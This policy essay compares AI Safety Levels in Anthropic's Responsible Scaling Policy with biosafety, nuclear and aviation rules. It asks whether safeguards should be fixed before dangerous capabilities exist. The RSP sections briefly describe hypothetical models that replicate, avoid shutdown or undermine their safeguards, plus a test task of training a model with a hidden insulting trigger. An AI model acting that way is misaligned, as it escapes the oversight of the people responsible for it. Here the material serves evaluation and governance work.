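# Whether biosafety levels and other safety-critical industries support pre-specified AI safeguards

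## Biosafety levels and the AI Safety Levels modeled on them

Companies that train the most capable AI models publish policies, called frontier safety frameworks, on how they will manage the most severe risks from those models, such as help with building a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Anthropic modeled the policy's tiers of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), on the four biosafety levels (BSLs) used in microbiology laboratories. Each BSL is a set of practices, equipment and building features, and these get stricter as the germs get more dangerous.

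Biologists wrote the biosafety levels for pathogens they already had, while Anthropic wrote its AI Safety Levels partly for models that did not yet exist. This raises the question of whether a company should list the safeguards for a dangerous AI capability before any model has it. A pre-specified safeguard is a protective measure that a policy or rule names before the system or activity that will need it exists. A safeguard catalog is a fixed list of the safeguards required at each level of risk.

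A company can specify safeguards too late or too early. In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) guessed that protecting models two levels above its current ones would take new security research and "multiple years of advance planning", so a company that waits for a dangerous capability to appear may have no adequate way to protect the model. But in the same document Anthropic declined to define all the future levels, saying that such definitions would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". Following an outdated list could lead a company to work on the wrong protections.

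### Three things a rule can fix in advance

"Set the requirements first" can mean deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, which safeguards to require, or how safety must be demonstrated. For example, a town about to allow balconies on tall apartment blocks for the first time could set a limit on risk, such as one fatal fall a year for every million balconies. It could require railings at least 1.1 meters high, with gaps too narrow for a child to slip through. It could also specify how builders must show that a balcony is safe, perhaps by hanging a set weight from the railing while an inspector watches.

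Any of these can exist without the others. The council could set the number of falls it would accept and leave the design to the builders, or it could require the railing without deciding on a number.

The limit on falls is a risk threshold, meaning the greatest likelihood and severity of harm that the rule-maker accepts. The railing height is a prescriptive rule, which specifies the measure to take. If the council had written only that a small child must not be able to fall off, that would have been a goal-setting rule, which specifies the result and leaves the means to the operator (here, the builder).

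Under the goal-setting rule, a builder may put up a glass wall instead of a railing, but must then convince someone that the glass will hold. The builder can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence might include load calculations, breakage test results and a maintenance plan, and the argument would explain why these show that nobody will fall through.

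A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that, once reached, calls for stronger safeguards. It is easy to confuse with a risk threshold, which concerns how likely harm is. For example, a model may be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but the likelihood that anyone dies as a result also depends on who can use the model, what obstacles they face and what else they would need.

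### The four biosafety levels

American laboratories take their biosafety levels from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with the National Institutes of Health. The manual first came out in 1984. More than 200 specialists contributed to the sixth edition, which CDC (2020) announced in November 2020. The manual is advisory, and each laboratory determines its level by assessing the risks of the specific germ and work involved.

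BSL-1 is for microbes not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults. A CDC training lesson gives a harmless strain of *E. coli* as the typical example. The room needs a door, a sink for washing hands and adequate lighting, and staff can work at an open bench. Many of the rules would be familiar from a school science class. According to the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) by ABSA International, the biosafety profession's association, they include a ban on eating and drinking, and the manual's sixth edition added that long hair must be tied back.

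BSL-2 covers microbes that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard. *Staphylococcus aureus* is the standard example, and *Preclinical coronavirus studies and pathology* (Baxter and Montgomery, 2022) also lists seasonal influenza. People in the laboratory mostly catch these agents through needle sticks, splashes or swallowing contaminated material. The laboratory therefore restricts entry, has self-closing doors, and moves any procedure that could produce droplets into a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that shields the worker from the sample.

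BSL-3 is for agents that can kill when inhaled, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Staff enter through two self-closing doors in a row and handle all live material inside a safety cabinet. The ventilation draws air into the laboratory to keep it from drifting out into the corridor. Workers also wear respirators, as Baxter and Montgomery describe. Training one person to work in such a laboratory can cost up to $7,000.

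The Ebola and Marburg viruses belong at BSL-4, the level for infections that are frequently fatal and have no vaccine or treatment. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US government's health-preparedness agency, describes two designs. In a cabinet laboratory, all the work happens inside gas-tight boxes. In a suit laboratory, people wear full-body suits with their own air supply, and the pressure inside pushes air outward if the fabric tears. In both, the walls, floor and ceiling form a sealed shell, and staff enter through an airlock and shower on the way out. Critical systems such as air handling have two backups each. Baxter and Montgomery counted only 12 such facilities in the United States, including those still being planned.

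The levels are cumulative, so a BSL-4 laboratory also follows the recommendations for the three levels below it. *Biosafety and biohazard considerations of HSV-1–based oncolytic viral immunotherapy* (Robilotti, Zeitouni and Orloff, 2023) reproduces the manual's summary of the levels, which also assigns to BSL-4 agents that are related to known deadly ones but whose own risk of transmission is unknown. The biosafety system therefore covers some agents that nobody yet understands well, provided that they resemble familiar ones.

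### The Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023

Version 1.0 of the RSP took effect on September 19, 2023. Anthropic said it modeled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on the American biosafety standards. The policy covered only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It did not attach a likelihood to that scale of harm, so it did not set a risk threshold in the full sense.

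Each AI Safety Level (ASL) pairs a description of what a model can do with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures address the risks of possessing the model, chiefly theft of its weights, and deployment measures address the risks of letting people use it. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief needs nothing else to run it. Anthropic meant "ASL-3" primarily as the name of a set of safeguards, but until October 2024 it also called models that needed those safeguards "ASL-3 models".

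ASL-1 covered systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program or a 2018 language model, and required no safeguards.

Anthropic classified Claude 2, its best model at the time, as ASL-2. Models at this level show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not yet much use to an attacker. They might provide information about bioweapons that is also available through a search engine, or that is harder to find but too unreliable to act on. The deployment measures were largely existing Anthropic practices: publishing a model card (a public description of a model's abilities and limits), enforcing a usage policy, training the model to refuse harmful requests and running software to detect misuse. For containment, Anthropic committed to securing the model weights against opportunistic attackers and testing new models for signs of ASL-3.

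A model could reach ASL-3 in two ways. One was to increase substantially the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. The other was to show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. For this second ability Anthropic planned a set of tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as passing a task, and passing half the tasks put the model over the line. (One of the five sample tasks was to retrain a small open model so that it insulted anyone who asked about its birthday and otherwise behaved normally.)

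The ASL-3 safeguards were much more demanding, and they were of different kinds:

- Before training such a model, Anthropic would secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. This is a goal-setting rule, though Anthropic also sketched the security measures it had in mind.
- Before deploying one, it would have world-class experts attack the model, probably for many dozens of hours on each topic, and the experts would have to fail to get seriously dangerous help out of it. Here Anthropic fixed a way of showing safety, together with the result that the test must produce.
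- It would run automated detection of misuse and keep records of what went into and came out of the model for at least 30 days. The retention period is about as prescriptive as a rule can be.

To know when a level applied, Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months, and during training each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute before the real danger point. If a model triggered a test and the next level's containment measures were not ready, training would pause while Anthropic worked out whether the alarm was genuine. If it was, training would stay paused until those measures were in place. In a statement to the British government, Anthropic called this commitment to pause or delay perhaps the most notable part of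 the policy.

Anthropic gave no list for ASL-4, only what it labeled a guess. It guessed that the level would cover models that had become the main source of national security risk in some major area, or that could replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop them. It also guessed that the protections would include outside audits, security better than that of the strongest technology companies, and an "affirmative case" that the model would not try to undermine its safeguards or cause a catastrophe on its own initiative. Such a case is close to a safety case. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that some of the methods for giving this assurance were still unsolved research problems.

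Instead of listing the ASL-4 safeguards, Anthropic promised to write them later, and the wording of that promise varies. In the policy's numbered commitments, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 *evaluations* before first training an ASL-3 model, and ASL-5 evaluations before training an ASL-4 model. Evaluations are tests that detect a dangerous ability, not safeguards against it. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4" by the time it reached ASL-3, which could cover both evaluations and safeguards. In the announcement, it explicitly said it would write the ASL-4 *measures* before reaching ASL-3. Anthropic could keep the narrowest of these promises and still have no ASL-4 safeguards written down when it began training its first ASL-3 model.

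### What Anthropic borrowed and what it changed

| | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Borrowed:** graded tiers | BSL-1 to BSL-4 | ASL-1 upward |
| **Borrowed:** stricter controls as danger rises | Each level adds to the one below | Each level adds to the one below |
| **Changed:** top level | Fixed at BSL-4 | None; Anthropic expected levels beyond ASL-4 |
| **Changed:** author | Government agencies, with over 200 outside and inside experts | The company that the policy binds |
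| **Changed:** what the levels cover | Mostly known agents that exist today | Current models, and more capable ones not yet built |

Anthropic acknowledged the last of these differences. It wrote in the policy that the highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs describe systems nobody has built, and it compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it". It also expected to revise its levels far more often than biologists revise theirs, and in the announcement it contrasted its policy with the "relatively stable BSL system". That description is fair, since the biosafety manual's sixth edition came out eleven years after the previous revision, which Potts dates to 2009 in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a slide presentation that shares the manual's title.

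Anthropic told the British government that it was adopting the RSP "unilaterally". ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had originated the idea of such policies and gave Anthropic substantial advice. But Anthropic's own board approved the RSP and could approve changes to it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body of the company.

At the launch, Anthropic used the biosafety comparison and also told its customers to think of the RSP as similar to the testing and safety design that car and aircraft makers carry out before selling a product.

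## What biosafety, nuclear and aviation rules fix in advance

### Biosafety: fixed levels, case-by-case assignment

The four biosafety levels list safeguards in advance, but choosing among the levels takes judgment. The American manual recommends precautions for many known germs, assuming the laboratory will use routine procedures. CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) say no single document could identify every possible combination of risk and safeguard.

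*Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the manual's 2009 edition, describes how to choose a biosafety level. The laboratory's director first considers the germ (how it infects people, how sick they get, whether a treatment exists) and picks a provisional level. The director then considers the procedures, because the same germ can call for different precautions in different experiments. For example, a hurried worker who runs a sonic homogenizer with maximum aeration puts about 200 times as much aerosol into the air as a careful one. After that, the director settles on a level, adds any extra precautions, checks the staff's skills and the equipment, and takes the result to a biosafety professional and the institution's biosafety committee. The 2020 edition has six steps instead of five, and laboratories must also revisit their assessments regularly, according to Stony Brook University's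 *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups*.

This process rarely changes what a level contains. The 2009 chapter says an assessment is unlikely to justify altering a level's building features, and recommends an independent check if one does. It also warns against choosing a higher level just to be safe, because staff may begin to bypass safeguards they find needlessly burdensome.

Biosafety rules set default containment levels for poorly understood germs. Laboratories handle patient samples with unknown contents at BSL-2 unless something points to a more dangerous agent. Anyone who wants to relax containment for a newly weakened strain needs experimental data showing that it is less hazardous than the original. For newly emerged diseases, laboratories use interim guidance, which can change quickly. The CDC's *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (2020),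 written for COVID-19, lists six revision dates between May and September of that year.

### The WHO's change of starting point

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a laboratory manual that many countries use as the basis for national rules. Earlier editions sorted germs into four risk groups and laboratories into four levels. Many readers concluded that a germ in risk group 3 always belonged in a level 3 laboratory, although the danger also depends on the procedure and the competence of the person doing it.

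In the fourth edition, from 2020, the WHO therefore bases precautions on the work being done. All laboratories follow a set of core requirements, such as good technique, staff training and safe waste disposal. If a risk assessment shows that these can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the laboratory adds "heightened control measures" suited to the work. For the most dangerous work, the WHO kept detailed, strict rules called maximum containment measures, so laboratories have the least freedom where an accident could be catastrophic.

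COVID-19 shows why assigning each germ a single biosafety level works badly. WHO (2021) pointed out that people were doing rapid tests outside laboratories, while growing the live virus called for heightened controls. PCR, which detects the virus by copying its genetic material, needed different containment from either. A single level would have been excessive for some of this work or too weak for the rest.

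Before the new edition came out, Kojima, Booth and colleagues (2018) argued in *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety* that risk groups and biosafety levels should be less central. Much of their case was that laboratories could be cheaper to build and run without being less safe, which could bring testing and research to poorer countries. They also wanted more attention to training and human error.

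The WHO sets no universal risk threshold. Beyond what national law requires, each organization decides what risk it will accept, which gives a laboratory short of money a reason to accept more. But under the WHO manual, an organization must not raise its acceptable risk to avoid paying for protection, and if it can't find the resources, the work should not go ahead.

### American biosafety policy in 2025 and 2026

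The US NIH began overhauling its biosafety oversight in September 2025, and in August 2026 it published a draft policy to replace guidelines that date back almost 50 years. The old guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, while the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) covers biohazards generally. Comments closed on October 19, and a timeline from NIH (2026) put the final policy in fall 2026.

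The draft would give local biosafety committees more freedom over familiar germs and less over new ones. At present, a committee needs NIH's approval before it lowers containment for any project. NIH (2026) would let committees lower it themselves for germs in risk group 2, which rarely cause serious disease. But if an agent is novel or newly emerged and the manual doesn't classify it, the committee would have to ask NIH to set the minimum containment, and could not approve the research until NIH did. NIH's definition of "novel" includes organisms designed with the help of AI. NIH also asked commenters whether to keep risk groups as the baseline for assessment or use biosafety levels instead.

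A policy that NIH announced in July 2026 goes beyond containment by prohibiting federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, as Baer (2026) explains in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily.

### Nuclear power: design criteria and safety cases

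American nuclear regulators put much more of the design into their rules. The General Design Criteria, in Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50, date from 1971 and set minimum requirements for water-cooled reactors. Criterion 26, for example, requires two independent systems for controlling the chain reaction, based on different principles. One must use control rods, which absorb neutrons, but the designer has some freedom over the other.

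In 2018 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published guidance that adapts these criteria to reactors that aren't cooled by water. Its version of Criterion 26 still calls for at least two means of control, including one that is independent of the others and different in kind, but it no longer mentions control rods.

Britain relies more on goal-setting. Operators must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means making improvements until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A nuclear site's operator proposes how to do this and defends the proposal in a safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation decides whether the case is good enough.

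Britain began licensing nuclear sites after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. Safety cases became central to its offshore oil industry after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, criticized the existing offshore regulations for imposing solutions instead of objectives, and recommended that operators submit safety cases. Safety cases can also be badly flawed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the accident found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. When the operator chooses the safeguards, safety depends heavily on someone being able and willing to challenge the operator's argument.

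Both countries also use numerical targets. The NRC's benchmark for core damage, meaning serious overheating of the reactor's fuel, is one accident per 10,000 years of operation for each reactor. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met it would average one such accident a century. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended a target ten times stricter for new plants. British inspectors also use targets for accidents that harm people. For accidents that would kill 100 or more people, the upper level is a chance of one in 100,000 per year for a site, and the objective is one in 10 million. Regulators use the core-damage and British figures to guide their judgment, and meeting one does not by itself earn a license.

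Even a risk threshold can depend on a particular technology. In some molten-salt reactors the fuel is liquid during normal operation, so a target for how often the core melts makes little sense. A limit on deaths or on radiation released would still apply.

### A new rule for new reactors

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any kind of reactor. The existing rules, Parts 50 and 52, are largely tailored to big light-water reactors (which use ordinary water), and many newer designs don't fit them neatly, as Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes. In the meantime, developers could apply under the old rules. In December 2023 the NRC issued a Part 50 construction permit for Hermes, Kairos Power's design for a test reactor cooled by molten salt.

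The new rule, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. It is optional and less prescriptive than Parts 50 and 52, which remain available, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The NRC finished the rule more than a year ahead of its deadline, and Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that officials expect faster and simpler licensing. The rule came during what K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes as a "wholesale revision" of NRC regulations under a presidential order. Part 53 is evidence that the old rules fitted new technology badly, but the wish to build reactors sooner also shaped the reform. No reactor licensed under Part 53 has operated yet, so the rule has no safety record.

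### Aviation: failure targets and software levels

Aircraft regulators set explicit limits on how often dangerous failures may happen. Under 14 CFR 25.1309, a catastrophic system failure must be "extremely improbable". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour.

Regulators got this figure by working back from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the allowance equally gives:

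(1 in 1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The figure of 100 was an assumption. The FAA accepts higher probabilities for less severe failures, such as one in 100,000 per flight hour for a "major" failure, which might greatly increase the crew's workload.

Software needs a different approach because it doesn't wear out. It fails when a situation exposes a mistake that was there from the start, and engineers have no good way to show that this will happen less than once in a billion hours. The industry standard DO-178C, which the FAA accepts, instead sorts software by the worst result of a failure. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and developers must meet 71 objectives for planning, reviewing and testing it. Level D has 26 objectives, and Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none. Among other things, Level A tests must show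 that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

DO-178C therefore fixes how developers must show that their software is safe but lets them decide how to design it. It does not assign a failure rate to any level, so the claim that software meeting the 71 objectives will also meet a one-in-a-billion failure target rests on engineering judgment.

When an aircraft has a feature that the rules were not written to cover, the FAA can write "special conditions" for it under 14 CFR 21.16. These must provide safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. They apply to one aircraft model and to later versions with the same feature. The Boeing 787 needed several sets, including the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) on crashworthiness, because its fuselage contained carbon fiber instead of the usual metal.

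### The Boeing 787 battery

Boeing also planned to use large rechargeable lithium-ion batteries in the 787. The FAA's general battery rules dated from 1965, with additions in 1977 and 1978 after nickel-cadmium batteries caught fire in aircraft. In its *Special Conditions* (2007) for the new batteries, the FAA acknowledged that commercial aviation had little experience with them. But phone makers and the electric-car industry had already found that these batteries could overheat when overcharged, lose capacity permanently when drained too far, and leak flammable liquid.

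The FAA issued nine conditions, similar to those it had adopted for the Airbus A380 the year before. Most set goals for the design, which had to prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure", known to engineers as thermal runaway, and keep explosive or toxic gases from building up to hazardous quantities. A few were more prescriptive and required automatic control of the battery's charging rate, and a sensor and warning system that could disconnect the battery from the charger.

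The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the conditions to require a way for the crew to put out a battery fire. It later explained that its main concern was preventing these fires, which it considered unacceptable in any situation. The FAA replied that its requirements were intended to prevent such fires and left the text unchanged.

On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in an empty Japan Airlines Boeing 787, a model that had entered service in 2011, at Boston's airport. Nine days later, a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787, which made an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA then grounded the American 787s. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours when these two batteries failed.

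The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Boston fire and concluded that a short circuit inside one cell had set off thermal runaway, which spread to the neighboring cells. Boeing had assumed that the effects of such a short circuit would not spread to other cells. The board faulted Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of an internal short circuit, and the FAA for not catching the problem during certification.

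The FAA identified the danger of thermal runaway more than five years before the fire, and its requirement to prevent it was sound, but the demonstration that Boeing's design met that requirement was flawed. Setting a goal in advance did not help much when both the company and the regulator accepted a mistaken assumption about how the battery would fail.

The redesign allowed for a cell failing anyway. In a 2013 directive, the FAA required airlines to replace the batteries and chargers, put the batteries in protective enclosures and install ducts to carry any smoke out of the aircraft. Boeing's new design also had better insulation between cells. The FAA continued to handle lithium batteries case by case, issuing another set of *Special Conditions* (2017) for non-rechargeable ones on the larger 787-9.

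### From rules to safety records

These rules are good evidence of what regulators thought necessary, but weaker evidence that the rules made the industries safe. The 2009 biosafety chapter states that experience shows the recommended safeguards work, but it also notes that reports of laboratory infections seldom include data on how common infections are, which makes risks hard to compare. NIH's 2026 draft would set up a national center to collect and analyze data on laboratory incidents and near misses. The WHO's manual cites a review in which human factors, rather than failures of engineering controls, caused most of the recent laboratory infections, so two laboratories with identical equipment could have very different safety records. In aviation, pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation all improved alongside the certification rules, so the accident rate alone can't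 show how much each contributed.

The rules also can't establish what would suit AI. Aviation regulators based their one-in-a-billion target on a count of past accidents, and the FAA had learned from phones and cars that lithium batteries could be dangerous before any 787 had flown.

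## What risk specialists argue, and the objection that AI is too new

AI policy researchers often look to older dangerous technologies for guidance, especially nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. Many are about weapons, arms races and treaties. Some newer works compare AI with nuclear power and other regulated industries, such as aviation, and are fairly optimistic that governments can adapt those industries' methods.

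Some of these works propose copying a rule, while others borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others study failures, such as the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. Hatz points out that AI has to resemble nuclear technology closely if a government wants to transfer a nuclear policy directly, but not if the aim is to borrow concepts or learn from failures.

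Hatz's count shows that the comparison is popular but not that it is sound, because the review left out works that draw no lessons from nuclear history. The specialists who disagree about AI safeguards also rely on argument rather than measurement. They have not compared the accident records of AI companies that fixed limits or safeguards in advance with those of companies that didn't.

### The case for choosing a risk limit first

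Under ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, an organization decides how it will judge risks before it assesses any. It then works out what could go wrong, estimates how likely and harmful each event would be, and adds protections until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not include a list of protections.

Anthropic's 2023 policy started from capabilities and matching safeguards rather than a risk limit. It called an ASL-3 model "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world, but gave no number. "Unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand, and the difference matters a great deal if the result might be a catastrophe. Capability thresholds have a similar problem. One example of a dangerous capability from ARC Evals was being able to guide most people with a life-sciences degree through making a bioweapon about as well as a specialist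 could. Without a risk limit, it is hard to justify setting the threshold at most graduates rather than one in ten.

The argument for fixing a limit in advance has three premises:

1. Safeguards are good enough only if the risk that remains is acceptable.
2. Nobody can judge this without deciding what level of risk is acceptable.
3. A company that decides after building a model has a strong incentive to accept whatever risk the model poses.

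The conclusion is that someone should set the limit before the company builds the model, but it doesn't follow that anyone should choose the safeguards then.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, turned this argument into a procedure. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, their term for a risk threshold. It then pairs risk indicators with control levels. A risk indicator is usually a score on a test of the model's abilities, and a control level is how well the developer's protections must work once a model reaches that score.

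Their example, which they label fictional, is about cyberattacks. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must protect it at security level 3, on a scale that grades how hard a model is to steal. This is meant to keep the annual risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that thieves who got hold of the model would have a 10% chance of doing that much damage within a year. To keep the yearly risk below 1%, the developer would have to keep the yearly chance of theft below 10%. If the next model raised the thieves' chance of success to 50%, the chance of theft would have to stay below 2%. (This ignores misuse by ordinary customers, which needs its own controls.) A developer that has set a risk limit and knows the model's abilities can therefore work out how much protection it needs. It can also work backwards from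 the protection it has to the most capable model it may build. Campos and colleagues expect developers to work backwards often, because they have few strong protections to choose from.

The difficult part is translating a 60% score into real-world risk. Campos and colleagues propose asking panels of experts to do this. A panel might identify which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points.

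Most of this work would happen before the final training run, because strong security is slow to build and a company close to release is under commercial pressure to cut corners. Developers would predict which indicators a new model will reach from the past relationship between computing power and ability. They would also look for surprises during training and revise the pairs if they found any. If a developer could not reach the required control level, it would have to stop development until it could.

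Campos and colleagues want a developer to fix the acceptable risk and determine "how much" mitigation it needs before deciding "how" to achieve it. They also want independent outsiders to check the tests. Ideally, they say, regulators would set the risk limit through a democratic process, and companies would set and publish their own limits until then. They acknowledge that current methods can't rigorously demonstrate that a given level of control keeps the risk below the limit.

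*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also argues for limits on risk, partly because a limit avoids "locking in premature safety measures". The company remains free to find better or cheaper protections. This is an argument for setting a risk limit in advance, but against specifying a catalog of safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test. They would not yet base decisions on a risk threshold alone, because there have been few AI accidents to count and nobody understands well why models fail. A strict risk limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. Regulators could require a detailed account of the reasoning behind a company's estimates, for example in a safety case.

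Other industries don't offer an obvious risk limit for AI regulators to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of regulators' limits on the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people. The limits varied by a factor of 100,000, from one in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI regulator would still have to decide how to weigh deaths against AI's benefits, which may be unlike those of a tunnel.

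Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), including Campos, come closer to asking for a catalog in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. They want future standards to require companies to specify which protections apply at which level of risk, and to justify the choice. But they also find existing standards too abstract for the most capable AI and too slow to change, with ISO reviewing its standards only every five years. A list that each company writes, defends and updates would fit these concerns better than a single list in an international standard.

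### Whether AI is enough like a pathogen

Manheim (2024) argued in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences between biological risk and AI risk matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defenses. AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure, the economy, courts or politics, and few of these are known to be robust. Decades of effort have also made laboratories much safer, while most remedies for AI risk are still theoretical.

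Manheim also argued that biologists have clear safety standards, which they tend to accept because the standards protect them too, since a careless laboratory worker may be the first person to fall ill. AI developers had no comparable standards, and Manheim wrote that nobody was in place to receive reports of incidents. That is less true now, because the European Union's AI Act, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, requires companies with the largest models to track and report serious incidents.

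Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that whether an analogy is good depends on the point someone uses it to make, and that it makes no sense to ask whether two things are analogous overall. He and Manheim, for example, are very similar in how their hearts work but probably quite different in their taste in movies.

Manheim agreed that analogies are sometimes useful, and did not object to citing COVID-19 to explain why people should act early on a fast-growing danger. But he strongly opposed the general claim that "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are". In practice, the two positions differ little. Hatz's review includes a 2024 paper that Manheim co-wrote, which draws on the regulation of nuclear power and other high-risk industries for ideas about auditing AI.

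Byrnes's test is useful because Anthropic makes more than one point with its comparison. The idea that protection should increase with danger requires only that developers can tell more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. The differences Manheim describes don't weaken this idea much. A fixed list of safeguards for each level requires more, because whoever writes it must know how the harm would happen and what would stop it. A wide range of targets and a lack of tested remedies are serious problems for such a list.

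They also affect how a company could demonstrate safety. When a commenter objected that immunology is full of uncertainty, Manheim answered that immunologists at least have accepted, if expensive, ways to settle a question. With AI, he said, nobody can verify that a system is safe without deploying it, and even deployment reveals little about later misuse. In his essay, Manheim argued against assuming that biology has already supplied risk limits, safeguards or methods of proof for AI, but he did not propose fixing any particular ones.

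Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, was concerned that AI Safety Levels, unlike biosafety levels, have no highest level. Kasirzadeh warned that this could make the standards a "moving target" and encourage companies to leave the hardest protections for levels they haven't defined. An open-ended scale also suggests that a strong enough safeguard will always be available for the next model, which may be false.

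Adding a top level would solve the problem only if it came with a rule for work too dangerous even for that level. The American ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research is one such rule. An AI company could likewise name a capability it will not develop under any existing safeguards.

Kasirzadeh did not call for a complete list either. The recommendations mostly concern how companies demonstrate safety. At the higher levels, developers would have to prove that a model is safe, leave wider margins for error and release it in stages, with new evidence at each stage. Kasirzadeh also wanted experts from several fields and countries to justify the numbers that define a catastrophe. Anthropic had not explained why it set the threshold at thousands of deaths rather than 100,000.

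### Principles first, detailed rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) asked how specific a government's requirements should be. A principle might be that AI systems should be "safe and secure", while a rule might require a company to test for dangerous abilities using a particular protocol. This distinction is close to the one between goal-setting and prescriptive rules, although a principle can be much vaguer than a goal.

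Rules are cheaper to enforce than principles, and companies know what they have to do. But rules go out of date, and a company can comply with them while missing their purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which designed diesel cars to pass emissions tests. Principles last longer and leave room for better methods, but it is harder to check whether a company has followed them.

They recommend starting mainly with principles and adding rules as knowledge improves. The recommendation depends on several assumptions about the situation in 2024:

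- The risks were changing quickly and nobody understood them well.
- Many safety practices were immature, and developers were in the best position to improve them.
- Developers' interests did not match the public's.
- Regulators knew too little to write detailed rules but could judge whether a company's practices were adequate.
- Developers could cope with uncertainty about what the law required.

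Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules. The assumption about regulators seems the weakest. An agency that lacks the expertise to write a good rule may also miss a company's bad argument, as happened with the Boeing 787 battery. Schuett and colleagues respond that governments should urgently build up expertise, with regulators and outside experts watching companies closely in the meantime. They would set broad duties and oversight in advance, along with the few requirements that people already understand well enough to write as rules.

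Nuclear regulation partly supports their view that the right amount of detail changes over time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began moving toward principles in the 1990s, after its detailed requirements had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But AI may need to move in the opposite direction, because its regulators began with less expertise than the industry. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators began with more, because the military had developed the technology first.

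### What novelty rules out

The objection that AI is too new is strongest against a list of safeguards. To write a good list, an author must know how a hazard causes harm and which measures prevent it. Nobody knows this for abilities that no model has yet, so at least part of the list will probably be wrong.

People can set a limit on risk before they know what the danger will look like. For example, a government could decide that no company may create more than a certain chance of killing 1,000 people, and the limit would make sense whether the deaths came from a virus, a cyberattack or something nobody had thought of.

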